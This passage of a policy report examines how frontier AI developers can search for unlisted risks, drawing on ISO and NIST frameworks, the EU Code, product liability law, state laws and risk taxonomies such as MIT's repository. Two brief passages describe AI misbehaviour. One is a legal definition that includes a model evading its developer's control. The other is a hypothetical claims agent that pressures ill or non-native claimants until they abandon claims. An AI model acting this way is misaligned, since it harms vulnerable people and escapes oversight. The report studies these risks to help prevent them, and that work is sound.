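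Very large harms also get too little weight. A company can't lose more than everything it has, so a disaster that kills a million people may threaten its survival no more than a lawsuit that bankrupts it. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established technique that sets the acceptable level of risk at what an organisation can bear without jeopardising its stability or long-term goals. That limit is sensible for financial losses, but it gives the public no protection against losses the company would never have to pay for.

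ISO 31000 allows an organisation to make public safety one of its objectives. ISO/IEC 23894 encourages this by including safety, fairness and privacy among its suggested objectives, and by recommending dialogue with diverse groups outside the organisation. A developer that took this advice could run a good search for harms to others, but it could also choose narrower objectives and still follow the guidance.

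Guide 51 removes most of that choice because its narrower definition of risk covers only harm, meaning injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment. Emotional reliance would count as a risk if it could damage users' health, regardless of its effect on revenue. The guide comes from the product safety tradition, in which manufacturers look for hazards and for the situations in which people could foreseeably encounter them. Ziosi and colleagues therefore take the structure of their analysis from ISO 31000 but give Guide 51 priority on content.

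The safety definition also has a gap. Serious harms that involve no injury or physical damage, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and interference with elections, fit it poorly, although the Code includes all three among the examples that signatories must consider. A developer that replaced ISO's broad definition with the safety definition would better protect strangers from physical harm but might overlook threats to their rights.

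### NIST on unanticipated and unknown risks

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI RMF, avoids both problems. It adapts ISO's definition but specifies that harm can affect individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet, and it mentions threats to civil liberties and rights. A company that followed it could not treat emotional reliance as purely beneficial. NIST also warns that failure to measure a risk doesn't show whether the risk is high or low, which helps correct the habit of treating untested dangers as small.

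The framework has four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" the system's context and possible impacts, "measure" testing and tracking, and "manage" the response. Each contains numbered subcategories, which describe results an organisation should achieve. In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), several of them concern unlisted risks:

- MEASURE 3.1 calls for people, methods and documentation to "regularly identify and track existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks". It is the closest thing in the framework to a duty to search.
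- MEASURE 3.2 asks organisations to consider how to track risks that current techniques cannot easily assess, or for which no metrics exist yet.
- MANAGE 2.3 describes procedures to "respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk when it is identified".
- MAP 5.2 calls for regular engagement with people outside the development team, and for a way to use their feedback about unanticipated impacts.

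MEASURE 3.1 covers a broad range of risks but does little to ensure that organisations look for them before release. It suggests identifying risks from factors such as a system's intended performance and its actual performance in use, and much of that evidence appears only after release. Before then, an organisation relies mainly on the map function, which leads to an initial decision about whether to go ahead. NIST describes that work as identifying known and foreseeable impacts of the intended use and anticipating risks from other uses. Organisations can perform the functions in any order and repeat them, so a careful developer could search for unanticipated risks before release, but a less careful one could reasonably conclude that this search comes later.

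Missing a risk during mapping would also affect testing. Eight of the 13 subcategories under MEASURE 2, including those on safety, security, privacy and bias, refer to something "as identified in the map function". A team that never thought of emotional reliance while mapping the system would have no reason to test for it in the safety evaluation under MEASURE 2.6.

MANAGE 2.3 applies only after somebody has found the risk, so it does not require a search. But it calls for a plan that works even when nobody predicted the danger, which a search cannot provide. A chatbot company's plan might specify who can switch off a feature within hours, how to warn users, and how to help people who depend on the feature.

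Detailed guidance on such plans is still developing. In May 2026 NIST brought together more than 400 participants to discuss incidents involving attacks, misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report, which records participants' views on gaps in preparedness and names new resources for model developers as an area for future work. ("SI" stands for superintelligence, the term that federal agencies must now use for AI under a September 2026 executive order, as Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports.)

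The greatest weakness of these provisions is that they are optional. Organisations may select the subcategories that suit them, and NIST notes that the actions are not a checklist. A developer could therefore announce that it has adopted the framework and still leave out MEASURE 3.1. Under the framework, where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage them. But this advice can only help with risks that someone has identified, and the organisation decides how much risk is acceptable.

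NIST supplemented the framework in July 2024 with a Generative AI Profile, which covers systems that produce text, images and other content. It lists 12 risks that such systems create or worsen, including access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, confidently stated falsehoods, harmful bias and weaknesses in information security. It also suggests actions under the framework's subcategories. For unlisted risks, the most relevant suggestions are to consult outside experts and users about emergent risks, and to update incident plans as people find unexpected uses for a system.

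The Profile acknowledges that some risks of generative AI are unknown and therefore hard to define or evaluate. However, it concentrates on risks for which evidence already existed and sets aside speculative risks from more advanced future systems. It is a good starting list for 2024, but a frontier developer in late 2026 is working with such advanced systems and should expect to find important risks beyond the 12 it lists.

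### What a certificate proves about the search

ISO/IEC 42001 is the only text in the table that an organisation can be certified against. Its main clauses use "shall", which marks a requirement, whereas guidance uses "should". The 2009 edition of ISO 31000 stated that it was not for certification. The 2018 edition dropped that sentence but still contains only guidelines, so an auditor has no requirements to check. ISO's guidelines on using ISO 31000 in management systems explain how a company can combine the two kinds of text but add no requirements. NIST does not certify compliance with the AI RMF.

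A company obtains an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate by having an independent body audit its management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to control its work. Some frontier developers have one, and Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. The company must have a defined process for finding risks that help it achieve its AI objectives or prevent it from doing so. The process must give consistent and comparable results, and the company must repeat it at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. The company must also separately assess the consequences for individuals, groups and society, including those of foreseeable misuse, and take the results into account when it assesses risk.

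The impact assessment does much to correct the focus on the organisation's own objectives. A certified company could not ignore emotional reliance just because it was profitable, at least once somebody had raised it as a risk. But the audit examines the management system rather than the model. Auditors can check that the company has a procedure, that staff followed it and that the records exist. They don't search for risks the company missed. Two companies could therefore hold the same certificate even if one had interviewed hundreds of users and the other had only updated last year's spreadsheet.

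A company with no process, or one that never repeated its assessment after a major change, should not receive a certificate. A certificate also gives outsiders some assurance that documents exist to inspect, which ISO 31000 and the AI RMF cannot do. But it is only slightly better evidence about an unlisted risk than the company's own statement that it looked for one.

Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a risk register should document not only the risks but also the scope and assumptions of the search, the methods used and the changes between versions. A reviewer could then see that a company had consulted only engineers, or had assumed that nobody would use its chatbot for companionship. Under MEASURE 1.1 of the NIST framework, organisations document the risks that they will not or cannot measure. Readers would then know which risks a clean set of test results does not rule out.

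### Standards written for narrower AI

Ziosi and colleagues criticise ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 for dealing mainly with narrow AI, systems built for a limited task such as screening job applications. Both standards appeared in 2023 but were largely developed before general-purpose models became prominent. An organisation that screens applications can describe the intended use, the users and the people affected, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no comparable description to start from.

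In the ISO process, an organisation sets the scope, context and criteria before it identifies risks, so a scope that is too narrow can exclude a risk as effectively as a fixed list. For example, a developer that defines its product as a coding assistant may exclude emotional reliance without considering it, even though some users will talk to the assistant about their lives. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most organisations do not systematically list ways people could misuse their systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature.

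Responsibility for finding unforeseen risks can also be unclear. ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that an organisation determine its role, for example as a producer, provider or customer of AI. But a company such as Google or Microsoft can be both producer and provider, and other companies may adapt its models for purposes it never considered. When a harm arises from combining a model with another company's product, each company can plausibly think the other was responsible for looking for it.

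A good reply to the broader criticism is that finding risks, analysing them and checking again when circumstances change makes sense for any technology. Ziosi and colleagues supply much of this reply themselves by organising their analysis around the structure of ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894. The standards' advice on scope and risk sources has aged much worse. A frontier developer could keep the process, define its scope by what people can do with the model rather than by what the company intends, and replace Annex B with a richer set of sources such as the Code's. The ISO texts would allow these changes but not require them.

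### Revisions under way in late 2026

A third edition of ISO 31000 is in preparation. According to the German standards body DIN, the project began in October 2024. Serbia's standards institute reports that a committee draft reached the consultation stage on 7 January 2026, and ISO's project page lists it at the same stage. A later entry from the institute shows that the comment period had closed by 1 March. Further rounds of voting normally follow, so the 2018 edition remains the one to use.

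NIST is also revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), but version 1.0 remains the published text. It carries a notice that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Removing the diversity references could affect the search for unlisted risks. The current text recommends teams with varied disciplines, experience and backgrounds, partly because they are better placed to notice existing and emergent risks. NIST could keep that advice on practical grounds, but a broad deletion would remove one of the framework's few suggestions about who should look for such risks.

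The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been developing a risk management standard, prEN 18228, to support Article 9 of the AI Act. It was still a draft at the end of 2025, and the shortage of finished standards was one reason the European Commission gave for proposing to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Article 9 concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the standard has to start from harm to people rather than from a company's objectives. Article 9 requires providers to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" and to evaluate others that emerge from monitoring after release. But it covers high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, and the obligations for frontier models are in a different part of the Act, so even when finished, the standard will not replace the Code's search for systemic risks.

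## How far a duty to search can reach

The argument for making developers search for unlisted risks has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Fixed lists of risks lag behind what models can do.
2. Some harms are too severe for society to learn about them by suffering them.
3. Developers see their models first and can search most cheaply.
4. Developers should therefore have to search.

### Objections to the argument

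Lists of risks lag because someone has to notice a danger before anyone can list it. Stelling and colleagues point out that AI capabilities can improve rapidly and unpredictably, possibly before adequate safeguards exist. Lawmaking is slow by comparison. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI, in June 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A company can revise its own framework at any time, as Google did when it added manipulation to its list. Faster updates shorten the delay between discovering a risk and listing it, but they don't make discovery more likely.

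Older high-risk industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI developers can rely on accidents in the same way, because a biological attack or a loss of control could do irreversible or global harm. Their reasoning gives little support to a search for slow or reversible harms, where evidence from real use may be better than a team's guesses before release, so a duty to search could reasonably concentrate on severe risks.

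A harm can be irreversible without being global. Izquierdo Grau's *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* recounts the case of thalidomide, a drug that went on sale in Germany in 1957 and that doctors prescribed for nausea in pregnancy. In December 1961 *The Lancet* published a doctor's letter suggesting that the drug caused malformations. About 4,000 affected babies were born in Germany, and what regulators learned from the disaster could not reverse their injuries.

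Developers can search for some unlisted risks more easily than anyone else can, but not for all of them. Before release, nobody else can examine the model without the developer's permission, and the developer also has the training data and the versions with the fewest safeguards. But the developer may lack the expertise to recognise some risks. A psychiatrist, for example, is more likely than an engineer to recognise emotional reliance. Companies that build products on a model also learn things about its users that the developer never sees. The developer also has a financial reason not to find anything that would delay a release.

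These are good reasons for developers to involve other people in the search. In Recital (e) of the Code, signatories recognise the importance of working with downstream companies and of engaging experts and lay representatives of civil society. The developer should still be responsible for the search, mainly because it controls access to the model and can pay for the work.

If developers had to pay for the harm their models cause, they would have a reason to search without a separate rule, so someone could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion. But that reason is weak for harms that are too large for a company to pay for or too hard to trace to its model, and a company's own objectives tend to neglect these same harms.

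A more practical worry is that searching may take specialists away from testing for biological weapon and cyberattack risks, which developers already know are serious. This is a good reason to limit the search but a weak argument against searching at all, since reading existing catalogues and incident reports costs very little compared with training a frontier model. Recital (c) calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk, although a developer cannot judge how much scrutiny a risk deserves before finding it.

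### Owing an effort or owing a discovery

A duty of result requires someone to bring about an outcome, while a duty of conduct requires them to make a proper effort. A courier who promises to deliver a parcel owes a result. A surgeon ordinarily owes careful treatment but not a cure.

A developer can't have a duty to discover a risk that no available method could reveal. Duties should guide what people do, and the developer would have no way to comply with this one. A legislature can still make the developer pay if the risk causes harm. Such a rule decides who bears the loss, and it can be fair even when nobody did anything wrong.

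In Commitment 2 of the Code, signatories commit to "identifying the systemic risks stemming from the model", which sounds like a duty of result. Measure 2.1 narrows this to the risks "obtained through the following process". A signatory that carries out the process properly has therefore complied with the measure, even if it misses a risk.

How much the duty can require depends on what other people already know. A developer that never considered a risk listed in a well-known catalogue has almost certainly not searched carefully, so in practice it has to find such risks. If nobody has published the risk but a competent team could discover it, the developer has to make a serious attempt to find it. If no team could discover the risk yet, the duty can require only monitoring after release and a plan for responding quickly.

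### What a developer can reasonably foresee

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", but the Act does not define "reasonably foreseeable". In the ordinary sense of the phrase, an effect is reasonably foreseeable if a competent developer making a reasonable effort could have predicted it as a real possibility, even if it was unlikely. The test can't depend on what the particular company foresaw, because a company that never looked for risks would then escape the duty.

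It is less clear how precise the prediction has to be. In negligence cases, common-law courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, rather than the exact chain of events. By that test, a medicine shortage caused by several companies' AI purchasing agents would probably count as foreseeable, because researchers have already described the danger of AI agents interacting badly. EU courts could demand more or less precision.

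The Act's wording may also cover slightly more than foreseeable effects. Article 3(65) does not require impact that comes from the models' reach to be foreseeable. In recital 110, the European Union (2024) describes systemic risks as including, but not limited to, actual or reasonably foreseeable effects such as disruption of critical sectors. A regulator might rely on this wording to interpret the duty broadly, but would still struggle to justify penalising a developer for missing something that no reasonable search would have found.

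### The state of the art

The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of models with systemic risk accept as the best at a given time. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which "goes beyond best practice". Where the Code requires the state of the art, a developer cannot defend a poor search by showing that its competitors, most of which barely commit to searching, do no better.

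Measure 2.1 does not mention the state of the art, but Recital (a) supports applying that standard to the search. In the recital, Signatories recognise that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless they can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk with less advanced ones. This exception is useful for a listed risk because a model that fails an easy chemistry test, for example, may not need a harder one. It hardly applies to unlisted risks, since nobody can conclusively rule out a danger they have not yet described.

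The standard is harder to apply in an immature field. The newest search method may come from a single research group, with no evidence that it finds more than older methods. Recital (f) gives credit for alternatives that achieve equal or better safety outcomes more efficiently, but developers have no agreed way to measure the outcome of a search. A regulator could therefore identify a plainly outdated method more easily than the best one.

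### How product liability treats undiscoverable defects

European law on defective products has long dealt with a similar problem. A 1985 directive requires producers to compensate people injured by their defective products, even without proof of fault. But a producer can escape liability through the development-risk defence, by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge when the product went into circulation.

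Izquierdo Grau traces the defence to the debate that followed thalidomide. A 1976 proposal would have made manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could detect. In 1979 the European Parliament proposed an exemption for such defects. The 1985 directive was a compromise that included the defence but allowed member states to remove it.

The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The test in British law was whether "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to have discovered the defect. The European Commission argued that this turned strict liability into liability for negligence. It lost because it had not shown that British courts would apply the wording that way. But the Court still set a demanding test. Producers are judged against the most advanced knowledge in existence, whether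 or not it came from their own industry, and what they actually knew is irrelevant. The main limit is that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation, and the Court left national courts to work out what "accessible" means.

That limit could matter a great deal for frontier AI, because companies keep much of their research private. A developer would presumably not be expected to know about a rival's unpublished finding, but it might be expected to know about an obscure paper in a foreign language, especially since, as Izquierdo Grau notes, machine translation has made it harder to claim ignorance.

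*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) will soon replace the 1985 directive for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product. It also extends the development-risk defence to the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, which includes being able to supply updates. Recital 52, which the legal database Lexaris reproduces, refers to the most advanced accessible knowledge during that period. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers normally keeps control of it after release. If scientists discovered a danger a year later, the company probably could not use the defence for harm that occurred after the discovery.

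Member states can keep their existing exceptions to the defence. They can also create new ones for specific categories of product, if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. Izquierdo Grau, writing about the 2022 proposal for the directive, wanted the defence abolished or interpreted very narrowly for AI, because unpredictability is inherent in the technology and producers should bear that risk. The argument is persuasive for a general tendency to behave unpredictably, which every developer knows about, but weaker for a specific defect that nobody could have found. The final directive leaves the matter to member states, so victims in different countries may have different rights.

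Product liability is a better guide to what a developer could have known than to how hard it should have searched. A developer that searches carefully but misses a danger described in an obscure but accessible paper may have fulfilled a duty of conduct, yet it could not use the defence if the model proved defective. A developer that doesn't search at all would breach a duty to search, but it could still use the defence if its model caused harm that nobody could have predicted.

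The directive also covers fewer harms than the Code. People can claim for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological damage, so emotional reliance could qualify if it made users ill. Discrimination and interference with elections would not qualify by themselves.

### Laws that define the harm in advance

California and New York take a narrower approach. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

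- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, uses the same definition. Both laws require large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers may need to look for new ways the three kinds of incident could happen, but neither definition gives them a reason to look for a fourth kind.

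Emotional reliance falls outside the definition because it builds up across many users and involves none of the three kinds of conduct. The medicine shortage would probably fall outside it too, even if hundreds of patients died, because the agents bought goods lawfully and remained under their users' control. A cyberattack on a hospital might not count either if human criminals supervised the model throughout.

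Both legislatures recognised that safety would depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but they put this in their statements of findings and intent, not among the duties. The first version of New York's act went further by prohibiting large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes. The amended law relies mainly on transparency and reporting.

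California's Department of Technology must annually review the definitions that determine which models and companies SB 53 covers. The review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk. The office in charge of New York's law may recommend changes to any part of it in annual reports starting in 2028. In both states, legislators would still have to act before the law covered an unlisted harm.

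### Whether an open duty is too uncertain

The American definitions have the advantage that a company can largely work out in advance what the law covers. Legal uncertainty was one of Meta's reasons for refusing to sign the EU Code, and the concern is reasonable. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company facing such a penalty should be able to tell what it has to do, and a duty to look for serious risks doesn't specify how much searching is enough.

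Making the search a duty of conduct removes part of the problem, because the company then has to follow a process it can plan and document rather than guarantee a discovery. Doctors, engineers and other professionals already work under standards of reasonable care that do not specify every step. Those standards are easier to apply, though, because courts and professional bodies have had a long time to develop them, and nobody has yet done this for AI risk searches.

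Official guidance could provide some of the missing detail. Under Recital (i), signatories are to interpret the Code in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. The office could specify a minimum search, such as the kinds of source to consult and the kinds of expert to involve. Recital (d) recognises that signatories may also be able to rely on international standards that cover the same matters. Companies might treat an official minimum as all they had to do, which would turn the search into another fixed list. But the Code defines the state of the art as going beyond accepted practice, so the AI Office would have grounds to expect more as methods improve.

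Legal protection for honest mistakes would help too. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those a developer made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A similar rule for searches could protect a company that looked carefully and missed something, if regulators judged the company by what was knowable at the time. The rule should keep the reasonableness requirement so that it doesn't protect a company that honestly believed a superficial search was enough.

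Lawmakers could also keep a severity threshold like California's and drop the list of three kinds of incident. Developers would then have to search for any foreseeable way a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths in one incident. The duty would cover the medicine shortage if it counted as a single incident, and companies would know how serious a harm must be for the duty to apply. It would still not cover emotional reliance, because that harm accumulates over many separate cases.

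## Risk taxonomies and repositories as starting lists

A careful search has to cover the risks in well-known catalogues, so those catalogues are a sensible place to begin. A taxonomy sorts risks into categories, while a repository collects individual risks from many sources. The frameworks that METR surveyed omit emotional reliance on chatbots, for example, but a developer could find that risk in minutes on the MIT AI Risk Repository's public page, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, which includes emotional dependence in its definition of "overreliance and unsafe use".

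A list can also help a team find risks that are not on it. A team cannot tell whether a risk is new until it knows what other people have described. If the list sorts risks by cause as well as by type of harm, the team can look for combinations of cause and harm that have no entries.

### How MIT built its repository

For *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) began a systematic search in April 2024 for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. They found 17,288 records and screened 7,945 of them, using software that learns from the reviewers' choices and puts likely matches first. Forty-three documents qualified, and by December 2025 the team had added another 31 that experts recommended. They copied every category and subcategory of risk as it appeared in the documents, which produced 1,725 entries. Many of the documents describe the same risks,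 so the entries cover far fewer than 1,725 distinct ones.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's database held about 770 entries when it opened in August 2024, according to the *Repository Update* (2025). The fourth version, released in December 2025, raised the total to more than 1,700.

The team sorted the entries twice, once into a causal taxonomy and once into a domain taxonomy. Each time, it took an existing classification, tried to file the risks in it, changed the categories when some didn't fit, and repeated the process. The causal taxonomy, which grew out of a 2016 scheme by Yampolskiy, records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Harm counts as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, even if the goal is not to hurt anyone. The domain taxonomy, which grew out of a 2022 classification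 of language model risks by Weidinger and colleagues, has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | What it includes | How often the source documents cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair treatment, toxic content, worse performance for some groups | More than half cover unfair discrimination |
| Privacy and security | Leaks of personal data, attacks on AI systems | More than half cover privacy |
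| Misinformation | False information, loss of a shared reality | One of the two least-covered domains |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Propaganda and surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons, fraud | More than half cover propaganda and surveillance, and more than half cover cyberattacks and weapons |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance, loss of human agency | One of the two least-covered domains |
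| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power, worse jobs, AI races, weak governance, pollution | Over 75% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Conflicting goals, dangerous capabilities, unreliability, AI welfare, interacting agents | Over 75%, but only 7% cover interacting agents and 3% AI welfare |

The first five rows use the 65 documents that Slattery, Saeri and colleagues had coded in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024 preprint) by its 2025 update. The last two rows use all 74. On average, a document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20. A developer that relied on one typical list would therefore miss about two thirds of the subdomains, and would probably find nothing about the interacting purchasing agents that could cause a medicine shortage.

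The repository excludes documents in languages other than English and classifications that cover a single industry or a single kind of risk, so it would not include a specialist list of failures in medical diagnosis. It also doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is. It lists both plagiarism and pandemics, for example, and a developer has to decide which deserves more attention.

### Four other lists

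Other organisations have built lists for narrower purposes. Researchers at several American universities and two companies created AIR 2024, and IBM created the AI Risk Atlas. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, and OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models.

| List | Purpose | What each entry describes | Main gap for an open search |
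|---|---|---|---|
| AIR 2024 | A common language for safety tests | A risk that a government or company policy mentions | Risks that no policy had mentioned by 2024 |
| IBM AI Risk Atlas | Helping businesses govern the AI they use | A risk, grouped by where in the system it originates | Harms that build up across many companies' systems |
| MITRE ATLAS | Defending AI systems | A tactic that attackers use against them | Harm without an attacker |
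| OWASP top ten | Directing software developers to the main problems | A weakness in an application | Anything outside the top ten, and most harm unrelated to security |

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) extracts 314 risk categories from eight government policies in the EU, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies. The researchers wanted rules that prohibit particular uses, so they excluded the companies' safety frameworks. The resulting list has much more detail on what users must not do with a model than on what a model might do by itself. Only 6 of the 13 sets of company policies explicitly discussed the unsafe operation of autonomous systems. Some entries also may not be harms. For example, Chinese rules led companies to prohibit "subverting state power", a prohibition the researchers describe as censorship.

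A list like this can also determine what developers measure. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) bases a safety benchmark on the same categories, so its tests would not cover a risk that the policies leave out.

The IBM atlas is more useful for working through a particular product. In *AI Risk Atlas*, Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) group risks by whether they originate in the model's input, its operation, its output or non-technical matters such as governance. Each entry explains why the risk matters and, where possible, gives a real example. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) reports that IBM has since added a category for AI agents. It also notes that the atlas is hard to match to legal requirements, because engineers think in stages of development while regulators organise their rules by type of harm.

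Ziosi and colleagues describe ATLAS as a catalogue of attack tactics across an AI system's life. It can help a team work out who might attack a model and what they would target. But a team of security specialists that used only ATLAS would miss both emotional reliance and the medicine shortage, because neither involves an attacker.

### What incident records add

Unlike risk catalogues, which mostly list what experts imagine could go wrong, incident collections record what already has. In January 2025, the volunteer-edited AI Incident Database held 869 incidents drawn from 4,406 media reports. The OECD runs a similar collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

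In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared the incidents with an earlier version of MIT's repository and with the risks that developers describe in "model cards", the documentation that accompanies models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Malicious use made up 22% of incidents and 17% of the repository's entries, but only 4% of the risks in model cards. Socioeconomic and environmental harm made up 18% of the repository's entries but 4% of incidents.

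Rao and colleagues conclude that both researchers and developers tend to overlook malicious use. This is more persuasive for developers than for researchers, since a searcher can find a risk that appears in a repository only once. The incidents are probably more valuable for their detail. A report of criminals using a fake video to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada helps a developer more than a general entry about realistic fake images.

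Incident counts are a poor guide to which risks matter most. Ziosi and colleagues explain that many databases depend on voluntary reports, so they favour events that attract public attention over those that are most likely or most severe. Somebody has to notice a harm, connect it to an AI system and publicise it before it can be recorded. Rao and colleagues attribute the low number of socioeconomic incidents to the fact that such harms develop slowly and are hard to trace. Past incidents also involved past models, so the records contain no incidents involving new capabilities.

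### From a merged list to a new candidate

A developer can start with these lists and, in five steps, find a risk that none of them contains. Suppose the developer is about to release a model that insurers and public agencies will use to handle claims.

The main difficulty in merging the lists is that their vocabularies differ. The IBM atlas links its entry on hallucination (false output) to what NIST calls "confabulation" and to "overreliance" in an older OWASP list. In MIT's taxonomy, however, "overreliance" includes emotional dependence, which is a different problem. A team that merged entries by name alone would lose one of the two risks. IBM's free Risk Atlas Nexus software stores links between several of these taxonomies, but the team should keep the original descriptions so that it can check those links.

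To map each listed risk to the model, the team asks which of the model's abilities and foreseeable uses could produce the harm. IBM's software can use a language model to suggest the risks relevant to a particular use. A general-purpose model has many uses, so the team would have to repeat this for each one, such as claims handling, coding and companionship.

The team justifies each exclusion using the test from Campos and colleagues, who require scientific agreement before a developer drops a known risk. For example, the team might exclude injuries from robots because nobody can connect its model to machinery. It should write that reason down, because the exclusion becomes invalid once someone can make that connection.

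A team can look for empty cells by combining MIT's 24 subdomains with its three options for who causes a harm and three for intent. This gives 216 cells, few enough to go through one by one. In the preprint, Slattery and colleagues show what share of each subdomain's risks fell into each cell. The cell for harm that an AI system causes intentionally is empty for both unfair discrimination and unequal performance across groups.

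The team therefore asks how pursuing a goal could predictably lead a model to treat some groups worse. For example, an insurer might reward the claims agent for closing cases quickly. The agent could learn to recognise people who give up easily, such as those who are ill or writing in a second language, and keep asking them for one more document until they drop their claims. This doesn't require biased training data. A standard fairness test might also miss it, because the agent can help everyone equally well and would do so in a test that didn't reward it for closing cases.

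The team still has to check that the risk is missing. MIT's coders put each risk in the single subdomain that fitted best, so an empty cell may only mean that they filed a similar risk elsewhere. The obvious place to look is "AI pursuing its own goals", where about half the entries describe intentional harm by an AI system. If the team found only general warnings about conflicting goals there, and nothing closer in the other lists, it would have a candidate absent from every list it used. It could then describe the risk properly and pass it on for analysis.

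Many empty cells do not lead to an unlisted risk. Six of the nine cells for AI welfare were empty simply because little had been written about the subject.

A team can look for unlisted risks by combining listed ones. Slattery and colleagues expect new kinds of risk to emerge where the domains in their taxonomy meet, for example when developers combine language models with robots. The 24 subdomains form 276 pairs, which a team can review, whereas the 1,725 individual entries form almost 1.5 million. A team that pairs overreliance with unreliable systems, for instance, might think of an outage that cuts off millions of emotionally dependent users at once. Crisis helplines might then receive more calls in one night than they could answer. A team that studied dependence and outages separately could easily miss that danger.

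### The case against starting from a list

Ziosi and colleagues cite Koessler and Schuett's warning that a taxonomy may give a misleading sense of completeness. Some of the advice that comes with MIT's repository adds to this danger. Slattery and colleagues suggest using its 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, and say organisations can demonstrate due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant one. Such documentation would be good evidence that a developer had considered known risks, but not that it had looked for others.

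Catalogues also contain only what somebody has written down. Apart from Google DeepMind and a few others, the most influential AI companies had contributed hardly any of the documents in MIT's repository. These companies see new models first, so the repository may lack dangers that only their staff have noticed. Rao and colleagues say the sources they compared also leave out the views of users and affected communities.

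Starting from shared lists can lead companies to search for risks in similar ways. MIT's domain taxonomy was developed from the one by Weidinger and colleagues, the AI Incident Database uses MIT's categories to classify incidents, and Campos and colleagues recommend starting from either Weidinger's list or MIT's. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that beginning with an existing framework imposes a particular "lens". If two companies start from the same framework and find the same risks, their agreement is weak evidence that either search was thorough.

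People also copy lists without thinking about them. Rao and colleagues found that 96% of the risk sections in the 64,116 model cards that had one were exact duplicates, and most contained only the default template. They suspect that many newer models are adapted from existing ones and that their developers reuse the original text. Frontier developers may well take more care, but they too could copy last year's list.

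The strongest argument for starting from a list is that people who search without one miss risks that others already know about. When the repository opened in 2024, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) reported that even the most thorough existing framework omitted about 30% of the risks identified across all the frameworks. Developers' own experience has gaps too. Overreliance and loss of human agency made up 0.6% of the risks in model cards, compared with 7% in the research literature. A sensible compromise is to have some people search before they see any list, and then compare their results with those of colleagues who started from one.

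An experiment could test whether taxonomies improve a search by giving similar teams the same model, providing only some of them with a list, and comparing the serious hazards they find. Slattery and colleagues do not report such an experiment, and they have not yet formally tested whether independent users can reliably classify new risks with their taxonomies. The comparison by Rao and colleagues is only indirect evidence. It gives developers good reason to read researchers' lists, but it doesn't establish that reading them helps anyone find risks the lists omit.

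## Deriving hazards from the design and use of a system

Engineers in older industries use catalogues of known risks, but they also find hazards by working through a description of the system that covers its parts, what each part should do, and who or what controls it. A team that does this for an AI product can find a hazard that no catalogue contains, because the team bases its questions on the product.

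IEC 31010, an international standard, collects risk assessment techniques from many industries. These techniques include HAZOP, SWIFT and fishbone diagrams. A newer method, STPA, comes from research on accidents in complex systems.

### HAZOP and SWIFT

HAZOP is short for "hazard and operability study". *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) defines it as a systematic examination of a planned or existing process, to find problems that could endanger people or equipment or prevent efficient operation. A facilitator leads a workshop through four steps:

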